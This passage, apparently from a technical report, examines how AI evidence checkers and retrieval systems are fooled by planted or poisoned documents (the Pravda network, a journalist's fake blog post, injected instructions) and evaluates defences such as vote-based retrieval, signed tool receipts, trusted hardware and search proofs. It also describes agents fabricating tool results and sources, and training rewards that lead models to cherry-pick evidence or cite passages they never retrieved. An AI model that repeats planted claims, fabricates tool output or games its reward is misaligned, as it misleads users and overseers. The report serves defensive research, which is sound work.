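The researchers also tried several defences and found them weak. At 1%, rewording the claim before checking it lowered the new attack's success rate to 39% for both systems. A filter that discards documents with suspiciously similar meanings was more useful, lowering it to about 26%. The same filter cut the earlier attack's success rate to between 10% and 14%, probably because that attack's documents were more alike.

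### Planted pages on the real web

A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, showed in early 2026 that a single web page can be enough to get a false claim into AI answers. According to Futurism, he wrote a blog post falsely claiming to be a world-class hot-dog eater. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though they occasionally noted that it might be a joke. Claude did not repeat it as fact. Presumably no one else had written about Germain's hot-dog eating, so there were no competing sources.

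A much larger and more disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, on sites that appear to be independent. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The test covered ten chatbots and 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder.

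Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a far lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, several times each, which produced 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but used the citation to support a falsehood in only four of them.

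Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their study is small, and they acknowledge it can't rule out other causes, such as chatbots making things up.

The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard attributes it to the network flooding the web to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the Pravda citations in their study came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets had not covered. The two explanations are compatible for a checker that searches the web, because a planted page is most likely to mislead it when no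 other source contradicts the page. Alyukov and colleagues also note that someone may create a data void artificially.

Later tests fit this account. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. That figure isn't comparable with the 5% because it includes claims that are only contested. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

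### Judging documents separately and voting

When honest sources also cover a claim, a checker can use them to limit the effect of false documents, but a model that reads everything together rarely does this on its own. In Wang and colleagues' tests, altering one document lowered accuracy by 11 to 43 points, even though two honest documents remained.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each document separately, and a program combines the answers. A false document can then corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from other documents.

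Suppose a checker judges a claim against each of ten documents in this way and returns eight verdicts of "supported" and two of "refuted". If an attacker replaces one of the supporting documents, the majority falls to seven votes and the minority may rise to three.

| Documents replaced | Worst possible vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8–2 |
| 1 | 7–3 |
| 2 | 6–4 |
| 3 | 5–5 |

Two replaced documents can't change the outcome, but three can force a tie. More generally, if the winning verdict has W votes and the other has L, then r replaced documents cannot overturn or tie the vote as long as

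W − r > L + r, or r < (W − L)/2

The bound holds whatever the false documents contain, including instructions to the checker, so a defender doesn't have to foresee the attack.

When a search returns a fixed number of documents, an attacker's planted pages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, and the attacker can't choose which those are. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the votes of the documents that would remain, and require a lead larger than the number of planted documents. Suppose the attacker plants three pages in the example. If the three lowest-ranked documents all support the claim, the remaining seven split 5–2, and three false votes can force a tie. If the lowest three include both dissenters, the remaining seven all support the claim, and the attacker can get no closer than 7–3.

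Xiang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer can be guaranteed when an attacker can plant one passage among ten. With no attack, Llama-2-7B answered 78% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For 69% of the questions, a correct answer was guaranteed whatever the planted passage contained.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. With this version, Llama-2-7B answered 64% of short-answer questions correctly, but the guarantee covered only 34%. Under two known attacks, it still answered 64% correctly, while the undefended model fell to 1% and 9%. The guarantee is lower because it has to cover every passage an attacker could write.

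*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces vote counting with a search for agreement. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model marks which pairs of answers contradict each other. A program then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The first model reads the remaining documents together and writes the final answer, so less information is lost than with keywords.

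The table shows the percentage of general-knowledge questions from one dataset that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when one of its ten documents contained planted instructions.

| Defence | No attack | Highest-ranked document corrupted | Lowest-ranked document corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

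ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and the corrupted document did little harm unless it was at the top. Its mathematical guarantee is harder to rely on. If the second model detected contradictions perfectly, the method would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. For a fallible model, the proof requires that at most a fifth of the documents are false and that the model's error rates stay within certain limits. With eight honest documents, the proportion of honest pairs in which the model wrongly finds a contradiction must be below about 6%, and this limit gets stricter as the number of documents grows. The model that Shen and colleagues used was wrong on about 9% of pairs in an ordinary test and 30% in a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include every kind of mistake, so they can't establish whether the model meets the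 proof's conditions, but they give little reason to be confident that it does.

Newer methods combine the answers or documents differently. *PRA-RAG* (2026) repeatedly samples small sets of passages and merges the results. In its default tests, at most a fifth of the retrieved passages were false. *RAGSentinel* (2026) discards documents that stand out from the others in a model's internal representations. It also assumes that false documents are a minority, and leaves higher shares to future work.

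### What the bound assumes

Honest documents have to be the majority among those that address the claim, which may be only a few of those retrieved. Suppose three of ten retrieved documents support the claim and the other seven don't address it. The vote is 3–0, but an attacker who replaces two of the three supporting documents wins 2–1, because the other seven don't count. Xiang and colleagues point out that when false documents outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the documents alone.

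They consider a small number of false documents realistic for web search, because an attacker can hardly take over all the top results. That seems fair for popular questions, but it doesn't hold in a data void or for a search that ranks by similarity alone, like the one that filled two thirds of DEFAME's evidence with documents from 1% of its store. Nor does it hold when a dishonest caller supplies the evidence, because then all ten documents can be false.

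Most of the sources can also be wrong even when none were planted. If a new prime minister took office this morning, nine older articles may outvote the one that gives the right name. Voting protects the verdict that the original documents would have produced, so it also preserves any error most of them share.

The assumption that sources are independent is the easiest to overlook. If nine sources each have an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If eight of them copied the ninth, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because all nine answers come from one source.

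Copies weaken the bound in the same way. Suppose the vote is 8–2 and the eight supporting documents are all news sites' reprints of one agency report. Going by the bound, an attacker would have to corrupt three documents to force a tie. But someone who alters the agency's report before the sites copy it can corrupt all eight at once and turn the vote into 0–10. The bound still holds, because it counts corrupted documents rather than the acts needed to corrupt them.

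An attacker can also produce the copies. The Pravda network has about 150 sites that republish the same material, and six of them among ten search results would form a majority. Publishing a false story on six sites instead of one takes little extra effort and works far better against a checker that counts votes among its sources.

A checker could give each source one vote, however many pages it has. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes a graph linking 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers, which could help with this, though their tests don't use it. Grouping pages by publisher would catch one site that posts a story ten times, but not a network that disguises its common ownership. Grouping pages by similar wording would catch reprints but not careful rewrites, and He and colleagues' filter had this trouble with their more varied documents. Grouping by wording could also count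 two honest reporters who independently described the same event as one source, so the honest side would lose a vote.

The last assumption is that each document bears on the claim by itself. The earlier claim that the founder of Acme was born in France would get no votes, because it follows only from three passages read together. Xiang and colleagues leave such cases to future work, but suggest splitting them into simpler questions that one passage can answer, with a vote on each. This would probably help, but an attacker would then need to win only one of the votes, such as the one on where Mira was born.

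RobustRAG can also put several documents in each group, which lets the model combine their information. But larger groups mean fewer votes. Ten documents in groups of up to three give four votes, so two false documents in different groups can turn a 4–0 vote into a tie. With one document per group, the same two could only change a 10–0 vote to 8–2.

### Giving credible sources more weight

A checker can give some sources' votes more weight than others. For example, it could give the insurer's official policy document a weight of 6 and each of five anonymous forum posts a weight of 1. The policy would still win by 6 to 5 if all the posts contradicted it. The earlier bound then applies to weight instead of the number of documents, so an attacker can't change the outcome by replacing documents whose combined weight is less than half the lead. This makes mass-produced pages much less useful to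 an attacker if the weights reflect how hard each source is to corrupt.

Shen and colleagues treat a document's position in the search results as a sign of credibility. When there are many documents, their method repeatedly draws two at random, favoring those ranked higher, and has the model answer from each pair. It then looks for the largest set of answers that don't contradict one another. In the tests with 50 documents, each document was 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it, so the first had about a 10% chance in each draw and the last about 0.06%.

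In one experiment, the method still performed decently when up to 40% of the documents were false, but the researchers had put the false documents at the bottom of the ranking. With these weights, the lowest 20 of the 50 documents account for less than 4% of the draws, while the top four account for 35%. At least one of the top four would appear in about 57% of the pairs, so an attacker who controlled all four could contaminate most of the answers. Weighting by rank therefore protects well against many low-ranked pages but much less against a few high-ranked ones.

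Whether rank deserves this trust is disputed. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had refused to rely on rank or dates because attackers can manipulate those too. Three researchers worked on both papers. The argument for using rank seems stronger for popular topics, but it fails completely in a data void. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so if every page on a subject is false, the false pages receive all the weight. Germain's blog post could rank first without any special reputation because only he had written about its subject.

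A checker could instead use credibility scores that don't depend on what else the search returned, and answer "not enough evidence" if no source scores high enough. It would then give that answer for some true claims that only minor sources have reported. Global Disinformation Index suggests a narrower remedy, which is to exclude sites on a regularly updated list of those known to belong to hostile states. The list can't cover sites that no one has identified yet.

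Credibility weights can even help an attacker who alters a real document. The false version of the insurer's policy still carries the insurer's name, so it would receive the weight of 6 and outweigh five forum posts that gave the right excess. To prevent this, the checker would need a way to verify that the insurer issued that text.

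## What signatures, receipts and search proofs establish

If the insurer signs its policy cryptographically, a program can detect whether someone has changed the flood excess and reject the altered copy before the checker reads it. The signature doesn't help if the software sends last year's policy, because the insurer signed that one too. Each cryptographic technique establishes one narrow fact about the evidence, such as who issued it or how a search produced it, and the relying party still has to trust someone for the rest.

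### Hashes, keys and trusted hardware

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a hash of 64 characters. Changing £500 to £250 in the text produces a completely different hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make finding two texts with the same hash infeasible. Anyone who has the correct hash of the original can therefore check whether a copy is exact.

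Publishing a hash also creates a *commitment*. If the insurer publishes the hash of its policy in January, it can't pass off a different text as the January policy in June. The hash doesn't reveal the text directly, but a short text is easy to guess, because someone could hash "The excess is £250", "The excess is £500" and so on until one matched. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing it prevents this.

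A *digital signature* uses two keys. The insurer signs with a private key, and anyone who knows that the matching public key belongs to the insurer can use it to check the signature. A *shared-key signature*, usually an HMAC, uses one secret key both to sign and to check. Anyone who can check such a signature can also forge one, so it is convincing only to someone who trusts the key holder.

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, can't read or change. The chip signs a hash of the program running inside, so a person elsewhere can confirm which program handled their data. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which needs no special hardware, is a short piece of data showing that a computation gave the stated result, without revealing its private inputs.

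### Five guarantees, from narrow to broad

| Guarantee | Usual technique | Whom the relying party must trust | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text is unaltered | Hash | Whoever supplied the original hash | Who wrote the text |
| This source sent it | Digital signature | The source, and whoever vouches for its key | Whether the source is right, and what it left out |
| This tool returned it | Signed receipt | The program that runs the tool and holds the key | Whether the tool's output is right or complete |
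| This model judged exactly this input | Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Whether the input was sound and the verdict correct |
| This search ran in full over this index | Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever built the index | What the index contains and how its builder arranged it |

The later guarantees cover more of the process, but they don't include the earlier ones. For example, a search proof can be valid for a collection of forged documents. None of the five guarantees establishes that a claim is true.

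A program has to check the signatures and proofs, because a language model can't do it by reading. Anyone can type the words "signed by the insurer" into a passage. A program that has checked the signature can give the checker an author label backed by that signature, unlike the labels that callers make up for Google's grounding service.

### A tool receipt, field by field

AI agents sometimes report results from tools they never used, or misreport what a tool returned. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system that records each tool call in a receipt so that a program can check the agent's answer against it. The model only requests the call, while the software around it, called the runtime, runs the tool and writes the receipt. In Basu's example, the agent searches a user's email and finds three messages.

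| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier | Lets the answer refer to this call |
| `tool_name` | `email_search` | Names the tool that ran |
| `input_hash` | Hash of the search parameters | Fixes what the model requested |
| `output_hash` | Hash of the raw output | Fixes what the tool returned |
| `result_count` | 3 | Allows a check on stated numbers |
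| `facts` | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | Allows a check on stated details |
| `timestamp_ms`, `duration_ms` | The time of the call and its length (150 milliseconds) | Places the call in the session |
| `signature` | An HMAC made with the runtime's key | Makes forgery detectable |

The model labels each claim in its answer with the receipt it relies on and the kind of support it has. For example, "Alice sent three emails" comes directly from the tool, while "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference. If the answer gives five emails instead, the program finds a count of three in the receipt and flags the claim. For a claim that the tool found nothing, the program checks that the count is zero. Models supplied the labels in about 85% to 92% of cases, and the system treats an answer without them as ungrounded.

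The signature formula in the paper covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the count or the extracted facts, although Basu describes the count as protected. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. An auditor who still had the raw output could detect the change by checking that output against `output_hash` and recounting. The model never receives the full receipt, so the omission affects later audits more than live checks. Adding the missing fields to the formula would fix it.

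Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Two thirds contained an injected error, such as "5 emails" in place of "3 emails", and the rest had none.

| Injected error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
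| A web source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checks took less than 15 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates in the table average 87%, and the six errors were equally common. It is also unclear why the system missed about 6% of the invented tool calls, since looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should fail every time. The rates may be lower for errors that agents make by themselves, which can be subtler than a changed number. Basu acknowledges that real errors may differ from the injected ones.

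Claims in answers with the top label, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7% of the time. Basu attributes most of the errors to wrong data from the tool itself, which the system does not try to detect. The 98.7% therefore depends on how often the simulated tools were wrong, and would be lower for a company using the same software with less reliable tools.

The shared key suits this design because the runtime both writes and checks the receipts, and the system is meant to catch only the model's errors. Such a receipt would be of little use to a customer in a dispute with the insurer, because the insurer's own software holds the key and could have forged the receipt. With a public-key signature, the customer could check the receipt without being able to forge one, but would still have to trust the insurer to record its tool calls honestly.

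### Fetching the source again

A runtime can't write receipts for calls it doesn't control, such as those made by an outside agent handling a long web task. NabaOS then checks what it can itself. It fetches every web page the agent cites, repeats calculations, looks for impossible dates and consults another source for important claims.

This independent re-fetching detects 78.4% of fabricated sources, as shown in the table. It can miss a fabrication or make an honest citation look false, because some sites block automated visits or visitors from certain countries, and pages change between the agent's visit and the second one. The network requests also add 200 to 500 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a long task but awkward in a chat.

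With re-fetching, the caller no longer supplies the page's contents, much as with a verifier that fetches passages from a stated address. Re-fetching confirms that a page exists and what it contains now. Planted evidence, such as Thomas Germain's false blog post about his hot-dog eating, would still pass because the page really exists.

### Binding an answer to a request

Some companies use language models through a reseller or other intermediary that could change the request or the reply. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the service attach a signed statement to each reply. The statement links a hash of the request to a hash of the output, and any client with the issuer's public key can check it. If the reply arrives in pieces, each piece adds to a running hash, so the client can detect a missing, extra or reordered piece.

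Intermediaries sometimes have good reason to change a message, for example to remove personal data. AEX lets them sign a receipt for each change. By Guan's account, a valid AEX statement proves that:

- the issuer linked this particular request to this particular output;
- named intermediaries signed each declared change to the request;
- named intermediaries signed each declared change to the output, starting from a version that the original source signed;
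- for a reply that arrives unchanged in pieces, the source signed everything up to the latest checkpoint.

It doesn't prove that:

- the output is true;
- no hidden prompt, search or policy system influenced it;
- a particular model or particular hardware produced it;
- a declared change was correct, reasonable or no larger than necessary;
- the client can see every intermediate version of the output.

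All of this depends on the issuer being honest. A dishonest issuer can sign a false link, and the statement then proves only that this issuer signed it. Even after finding a working public key on the issuer's website, the client still has to decide whether to trust that issuer.

Suppose the insurer's software calls its checker through AEX. The request contains the claim and three passages, and the checker returns "supported". An auditor could later confirm that the verdict belongs to that claim and those passages, so the software couldn't attach the verdict to different evidence. But the auditor would learn nothing about a fourth passage that the software never sent.

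### A judgement inside trusted hardware

AEX doesn't show which model produced an output, but trusted hardware can. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that answers questions about private documents without revealing the sensitive details in them. One language model writes the answer, and another, the monitor, judges whether the answer leaks anything. Both run in a trusted execution environment, which signs a chain of statements:

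model statement = Sign(Hash(model weights), nonce)

input statement = Sign(Hash(input), nonce)

answer statement = Sign(Hash(instructions, input statement, model statement, output), nonce)

monitor statement = Sign(Hash(monitor, answer statement, verdict), nonce)

The person who wants to check the statements supplies the nonce, a fresh random number that stops the operator from reusing old statements. Each later statement contains a hash of the earlier ones, which ties the monitor's verdict to one output from one model given one input. If the operator later substitutes another document, the hashes no longer match.

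The same chain could serve an evidence checker if the claim and passages replaced the input. A relying party could then confirm that a particular checker with particular instructions had judged exactly those passages. To check the hashes, they would need the passages or a commitment that the owner had published, because the hash of an unknown text does not reveal what the checker read.

In the document task, signing added about 0.1% to the computing time, plus about a minute at the start to hash each model's weights. Running the monitor took 8.6 seconds per answer, far longer than signing its verdict.

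The relying party must trust the hardware manufacturers, in this case Intel and Nvidia. Duddu and He don't cover side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip by observing, for example, its timing or memory use. They also don't claim that the monitor is always right. With one of the three models tested, about 5% of the final answers to indirect questions still revealed sensitive details, and the hardware would still sign the statements behind those answers.

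A caller can also choose which valid statements to show. The insurer's software could run the checker on ten sets of passages and show the customer only the run that returned "supported". AEX or trusted hardware would correctly certify that run, but the customer wouldn't know about the other nine.

A record of the whole account could expose the other runs. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) links each exchange with a model to the previous one by its hash, and combines all of a user's conversations into one value that the user and the server both sign. Deleting a conversation leaves a marker in the record. An auditor who can see everything in the insurer's account could then count the attempts made from it, but not those made from a second account. A user who shares only part of a conversation gets separate signatures for that part. The recipient can tell that nobody altered it, but not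 what the user left out.

### Websites, media files and what vendors offer

Web-session proofs, which systems such as TLSNotary produce, let a user prove to others what a website sent, even if the site doesn't sign its pages. Ordinary web encryption can't do this because the browser and the site share the session's keys, so the user could have forged the record. In a web-session proof, a third party takes part in the session so that the user doesn't hold the complete key. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust that the third party didn't collude with the user, and what the site sent can still be wrong.

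Content credentials do a similar job for photographs, videos and other media files. They follow a standard from an industry group called C2PA, and give each file a signed history of how it was made and edited. A checker could use this history to tell an original photograph from an altered one. The history doesn't establish that the caption describes the scene correctly.

Most of these measures are not yet part of the large commercial model services. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as of September 2026.

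| Measure | What the four vendors offer |
|---|---|
| Signatures on a model's reasoning | Anthropic and Google |
| A certificate linking the full input, model and output | None |
| Trusted hardware as an option in the model service | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output | None |
| Citations to retrieved sources | All four, without cryptographic proof of the source |

Anthropic's and Google's signatures let each company recognise its own model's reasoning when a developer sends it back in a later request. Google's signatures also cover tool calls. Outsiders can't use either company's signatures to verify where an output came from.

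Ansari thinks trusted hardware is achievable within two or three years, because Google and Amazon already rent it out and only need to connect it to their model services. A company that runs its own checker on rented machines can already use it. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models are further off. Basu notes that one recent system takes minutes per query, and that a model can run correctly and still give a false answer.

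### From membership to search

A signature on a whole policy is inconvenient when the checker receives only a few passages, because checking it requires the entire text. A *Merkle tree* solves this problem. Suppose the policy has four sections with hashes a, b, c and d. The insurer hashes them in pairs, hashes the two results together, and signs the final value, called the root:

root = Hash(Hash(a, b), Hash(c, d))

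To prove that the third section belongs to the policy, the software supplies that section's text along with d and Hash(a, b). The recipient computes c from the text, uses the supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares the root with the signed value. The number of hashes in a proof grows slowly with the size of the collection, reaching 25 for 20 million passages.

A Merkle proof shows that an item is in a collection, but not that every relevant item was sent. If the fourth section of an insurance policy excludes flood damage to basements, the provider's software can send the checker the first three sections with valid proofs and omit the exclusion. Sending the whole policy would prove that nothing was left out, but no checker can read a whole collection of 20 million passages. For a collection that large, the checker needs proof that the provider selected the passages by an agreed search.

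### What Atlas and V3DB prove

Most of these searches compare meanings by looking for the passages whose embedding vectors are nearest to the query's. Comparing the query with every vector is slow, so providers build an index that lets the search examine only a small part of the collection. A dishonest provider could cut the search short, use an old index or remove a result.

Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, give a zero-knowledge proof for a widely used method called HNSW. Its index is a network in which each vector has links to others near it. The search starts at a fixed point and keeps following links to vectors closer to the query. Before answering any query, the provider publishes a commitment c to the index G. For a query q and a list of results R, the proof establishes that the provider knows an index G for which

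R = Search(G, q) and c = Commit(G)

The results equal the output of the specified search on the committed index. The client learns the results but nothing else about the index.

To prove this, the provider shows that every link it followed is in the committed index, that it computed the distances correctly, and that it moved to the nearest candidate at each step. The proof must also cover the record of which vectors the search has already considered. The search skips those vectors, so a provider could otherwise hide a passage by falsely marking its vector as considered. Atlas prevents this by requiring each mark to point to an earlier step where the vector appeared.

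*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a search was run correctly. The search groups vectors into clusters and looks only in the clusters nearest to the query. The provider commits to each version of its collection, called a snapshot, and produces a proof only when a client challenges a result. The table gives each paper's own measurements, which come from different machines.

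| System | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 40 ms |
| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 70 ms |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 1,940 ms |
| V3DB | Up to 8,192 | 128 | 0.79 s | 8 ms |
| V3DB | Up to 65,536 | 256 | 24.16 s | 11 ms |

Atlas takes only two and a half times as long to prove a search over a hundred times as many vectors, because the proof covers the steps of the search and not the whole index. Longer vectors add far more time. In a test that answered questions from text, proving each query took 13.3 seconds with the best settings. Shortening the vectors reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. Both times are too long for a chatbot that checks every reply within half a second, so proving only disputed results, as V3DB does, seems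 more practical for now.

Both searches are approximate, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the search found the true nearest vector. The Atlas rows use the smallest settings that found it for more than 90% of queries, so the search could still miss it in nearly one query in ten. On a standard set of a million vectors, V3DB's search found the nearest vector for only about 50% of queries, though that vector was among its top 100 results for 96%. In Avramov and colleagues' comparison on the same set, Atlas exceeded V3DB's highest success rate with a proof that took 0.64 seconds, compared with 29.2 seconds for V3DB.

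A search that reads every record avoids this loss. Duddu and He's trusted environment includes such a search and signs a hash of the records it covered. The model processes the records one at a time, so the search time grows in proportion to the number of records. Duddu and He consider the method impractical beyond about 100,000 records, though they tested how it scales only up to 80 records.

### What a proved search can still hide

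The index's contents and construction remain unproved. Avramov and colleagues state their guarantee for the index and not for the underlying database, and leave the question of whether the provider built the index properly to other methods. A provider who wants to keep a passage from clients has several options before publishing the commitment:

- Leave the passage out of the collection.
- Include it in the Atlas index but give it no incoming links, so that the search can never reach it. The provider could still produce a valid Merkle proof that the passage is in the collection.
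- Store the wrong vector for it, which places it far from the queries it should answer. Neither system proves that an embedding model derived the vectors from the text.
- Mark its slot as empty padding in V3DB, which makes the search ignore it.

An auditor with access to the documents could rebuild the index and compare it with the commitment. Avramov and colleagues note that existing techniques can also prove that an index's links connect vectors that are actually close together. That would address the missing links but not a missing document.

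Planted documents also pass these checks. If eight false documents rank highest because their wording resembles the query, both systems will prove that the search correctly returned them. The proof rules out tampering by the search provider, but not by the people who wrote the pages.

A commitment may help mainly by making the provider choose what to leave out before it knows the question. Without one, the provider can look at a claim first and then decide which evidence to withhold. Choosing in advance is harder but often still possible. An insurer, for example, knows that customers will ask about floods. Announcing the sleeping-pill tests in advance has a similar effect to a commitment.

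Clients also need to know which commitment is current. A search proof over last year's policies would still be valid, because the old snapshot has its own valid commitment. Qiu and colleagues leave this to the application, which could use, for example, a public log that a provider can only add to. Such a log would also make it harder for a provider to show different clients different versions. Their system can't force a provider to produce a proof, so a client has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal.

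### A tool that prints only 20 results

Suppose the archive search that Jeffries examined came with a signed receipt and a search proof, and again printed "Found 20 document(s)" for 1920 when 4,772 matched. The agent then answers that there are exactly 20.

The receipt identifies the tool and ties it to a specific query and output. Its signature is valid however the runtime computes `result_count`, but the verdict on the agent's false answer depends on that number. If the runtime counts the documents in the printed list, it records 20, and the answer earns the top label. If it counts the matches before the tool cuts them off, it records 4,772, and the program flags the answer.

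A search proof in the style of Atlas would show that these 20 documents are the correct output of a search set to return 20. Such a search returns 20 results however many relevant documents exist, so the proof does not show how many there are. But the limit of 20 is one of the public settings that anyone verifying the proof needs. A program could pass that limit to the checker, which would then have a reason to doubt the answer.

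| Fault | Signed receipt | Search proof |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a search it never ran | Caught | Caught, because no valid proof exists |
| The search provider replaces one of the 20 results | Missed | Caught |
| The provider searches an old index | Missed | Caught if the client knows the current commitment |
| The tool stops at 20 of 4,772 | Caught only if the runtime counts before the cut-off | Missed, though the settings reveal the limit |
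| The archive never entered a document in its index | Missed | Missed |

A checker that knows the limit can call "exactly 20" unsupported but not false, because the archive might hold exactly 20 such documents. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) makes the same point about agents that look up records. A full list or a total shows how many records match, but a lookup that returns only the first match doesn't, even if it states its limit.

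A date search allows a stronger proof than a search by meaning, because dates have an order. The archive could commit to a numbered list with one entry for each document and year, sorted by year. If the last entry before 1920 is number 6,000 and the first entry after 1920 is number 10,773, there must be 4,772 entries for 1920. Two short Merkle proofs would establish those positions, provided that the archive had sorted and numbered the list correctly. Printing the total in the signed part of the receipt would take even less work, but the user would have to trust the archive's count.

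## Training a model on verdicts about evidence it chose

Developers also use checkers' verdicts to train models. Training reinforces the use of evidence that received a high score, so it can produce one-sided evidence even when nobody wants it. In the earlier cases of selective and planted evidence, by contrast, someone usually wanted a false claim to pass.

### How the loop works

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For each question, the policy searches, picks passages to cite and writes an answer. A checker scores how well the cited passages support the answer, and that score becomes the reward. The training program then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The policy is both writer and caller, so it controls both inputs to V(claim, evidence).

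Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, or a close relative of it. The policy answers the same question several times, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the question is whether the sleeping pill works, and the search returns all twenty reports, one of them positive. Two of the policy's four answers claim that the pill works and cite the positive report, which states this directly. The checker gives each of them 0.9. The other two claim that it doesn't work and cite a negative report. That report states only that one trial found no effect, so the checker gives each of these answers 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the false answers have an advantage of +1 and the true ones −1.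 The checker read every passage correctly, but the update still favours the false answers, because no single negative report supports the true answer as strongly as the positive report seems to support the false one.

Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect without any training. Suppose all of a model's answers to a hard question are wrong, and the checker passes 2% of them. If a developer generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that a wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, provided the checker's errors are independent.

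### WebGPT and GopherCite

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind recognised this problem in the first large systems of this kind. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages. The model then wrote an answer from its quotes. People compared pairs of answers along with the quotes, and a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

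The quotes spared the human raters from doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. When OpenAI announced the work, it predicted that citations would eventually not be enough to judge accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick them.

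*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a quote from a web page. The software forced every quote to match its source exactly, which prevented misquotation but not selective quotation. GopherCite wrote its claim first and then the quote. The reward model received only that quote, because users would see only the quote. A sentence elsewhere on the page that contradicted the quote could not affect the reward.

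GopherCite did well on ordinary factual questions, where raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59.3% of its answers met the same standard, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that answering with a supporting quote favours such answers. Hardly any sources state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote in support of a true answer.

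### Citing a passage the model never retrieved

A developer can test a reward for loopholes before training on it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, did this for a reward meant for search agents. The base reward gives points for the quality and grounding of the answer, and deducts them for tool use, invalid actions and various signs of cheating. The researchers added three detectors, each a simple program that compares the answer with the search log and the list of passages in the collection:

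| Detector | Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| U | The agent answers without searching | 1.6 |
| L | The agent cites a real passage that it never retrieved | 1.2 |
| F | The agent cites a passage that doesn't exist | 1.0 |

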